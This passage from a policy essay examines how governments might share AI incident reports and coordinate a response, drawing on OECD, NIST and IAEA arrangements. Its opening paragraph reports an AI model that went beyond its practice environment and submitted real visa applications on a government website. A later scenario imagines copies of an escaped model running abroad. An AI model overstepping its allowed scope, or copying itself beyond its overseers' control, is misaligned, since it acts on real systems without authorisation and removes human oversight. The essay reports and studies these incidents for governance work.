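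Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise filling in a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there over several months. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the American guidance, but in the OECD's terms it would arguably be a hazard at most, because it is hard to name anyone it harmed. Two governments could therefore report the same event under different categories. A conversion table, which would still have to be written, could fix that.

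Governments may readily exchange reports that contain nothing sensitive, but such reports would help little in an emergency because B could not act on a notice without sensitive details. Hoefer adds that plaintiffs or prosecutors could use a candid report against the company. Cormann's promise to protect good-faith reports addresses part of this problem, but it would not make a government comfortable revealing where a valuable model is running.

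### Would shared reports lead to a shared response?

Reports do not reliably lead to action even within one jurisdiction, and they are probably no more likely to between governments that distrust each other. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules do not ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to make AI safer. For instance, the EU received a report about the Hugging Face break-in, but its rules do not require an outside investigation.

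Reporting and response also involve different work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes them from each other and from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. An analyst comparing a year of reports can take weeks over an unclear case, but an official who wants to stop a copy of an AI system in another country needs to reach someone there with the power to act, possibly within an hour.

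Shared reports would still help, because regular contact builds trust and responders would have to guess without information. But there is no reason to expect a reporting system to become a response system by itself. The IAEA can handle both reporting and response after a nuclear accident only because states wrote a separate convention for each. Governments would have to make a similar decision to create an AI response centre, and no existing body can make it for them.

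### The seven questions put to the bodies together

Suppose countries A and B belong to both the OECD and the network of institutes, while C belongs only to the UN. The company in A discovers copies of its model in B and C.

None of these bodies would have detected the copies. The OECD's monitor would pick up the case once journalists had reported it, and the institutes could examine the model if somebody gave them access. The OECD's severity scale could be a starting point for a threshold, since "serious hazard" would fit an escaped model well, but no level on the scale requires anyone to send an alert. None of the bodies sets a deadline for one government to notify another. A's institute could choose to call B's within minutes, but A would have to find its own way of reaching C, perhaps through an embassy.

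The OECD's list is the best available basis for deciding what a notice should contain. It has fields for the model's name, the countries involved and what people have done so far, but the list of rented accounts and the digital fingerprint of the files would have to go under supporting material or additional information.

Each government would keep its own authority. The network could recommend a way to test the copies, but B's officials would have to order the cloud provider to shut them down. C may have no officials who could give that order. Help would depend on goodwill, and B would be more likely than C to receive it because B's experts already work with A's. None of the bodies has promised to send specialists to C or to pay for them.

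The institutes are writing more guidance, the OECD can revise its form as governments test it, and the UN's members will meet again in May. None of these bodies has announced an emergency exercise like the one the IAEA runs every few years. Such an exercise would show governments whether officials in one country could reach anyone in another outside working hours.
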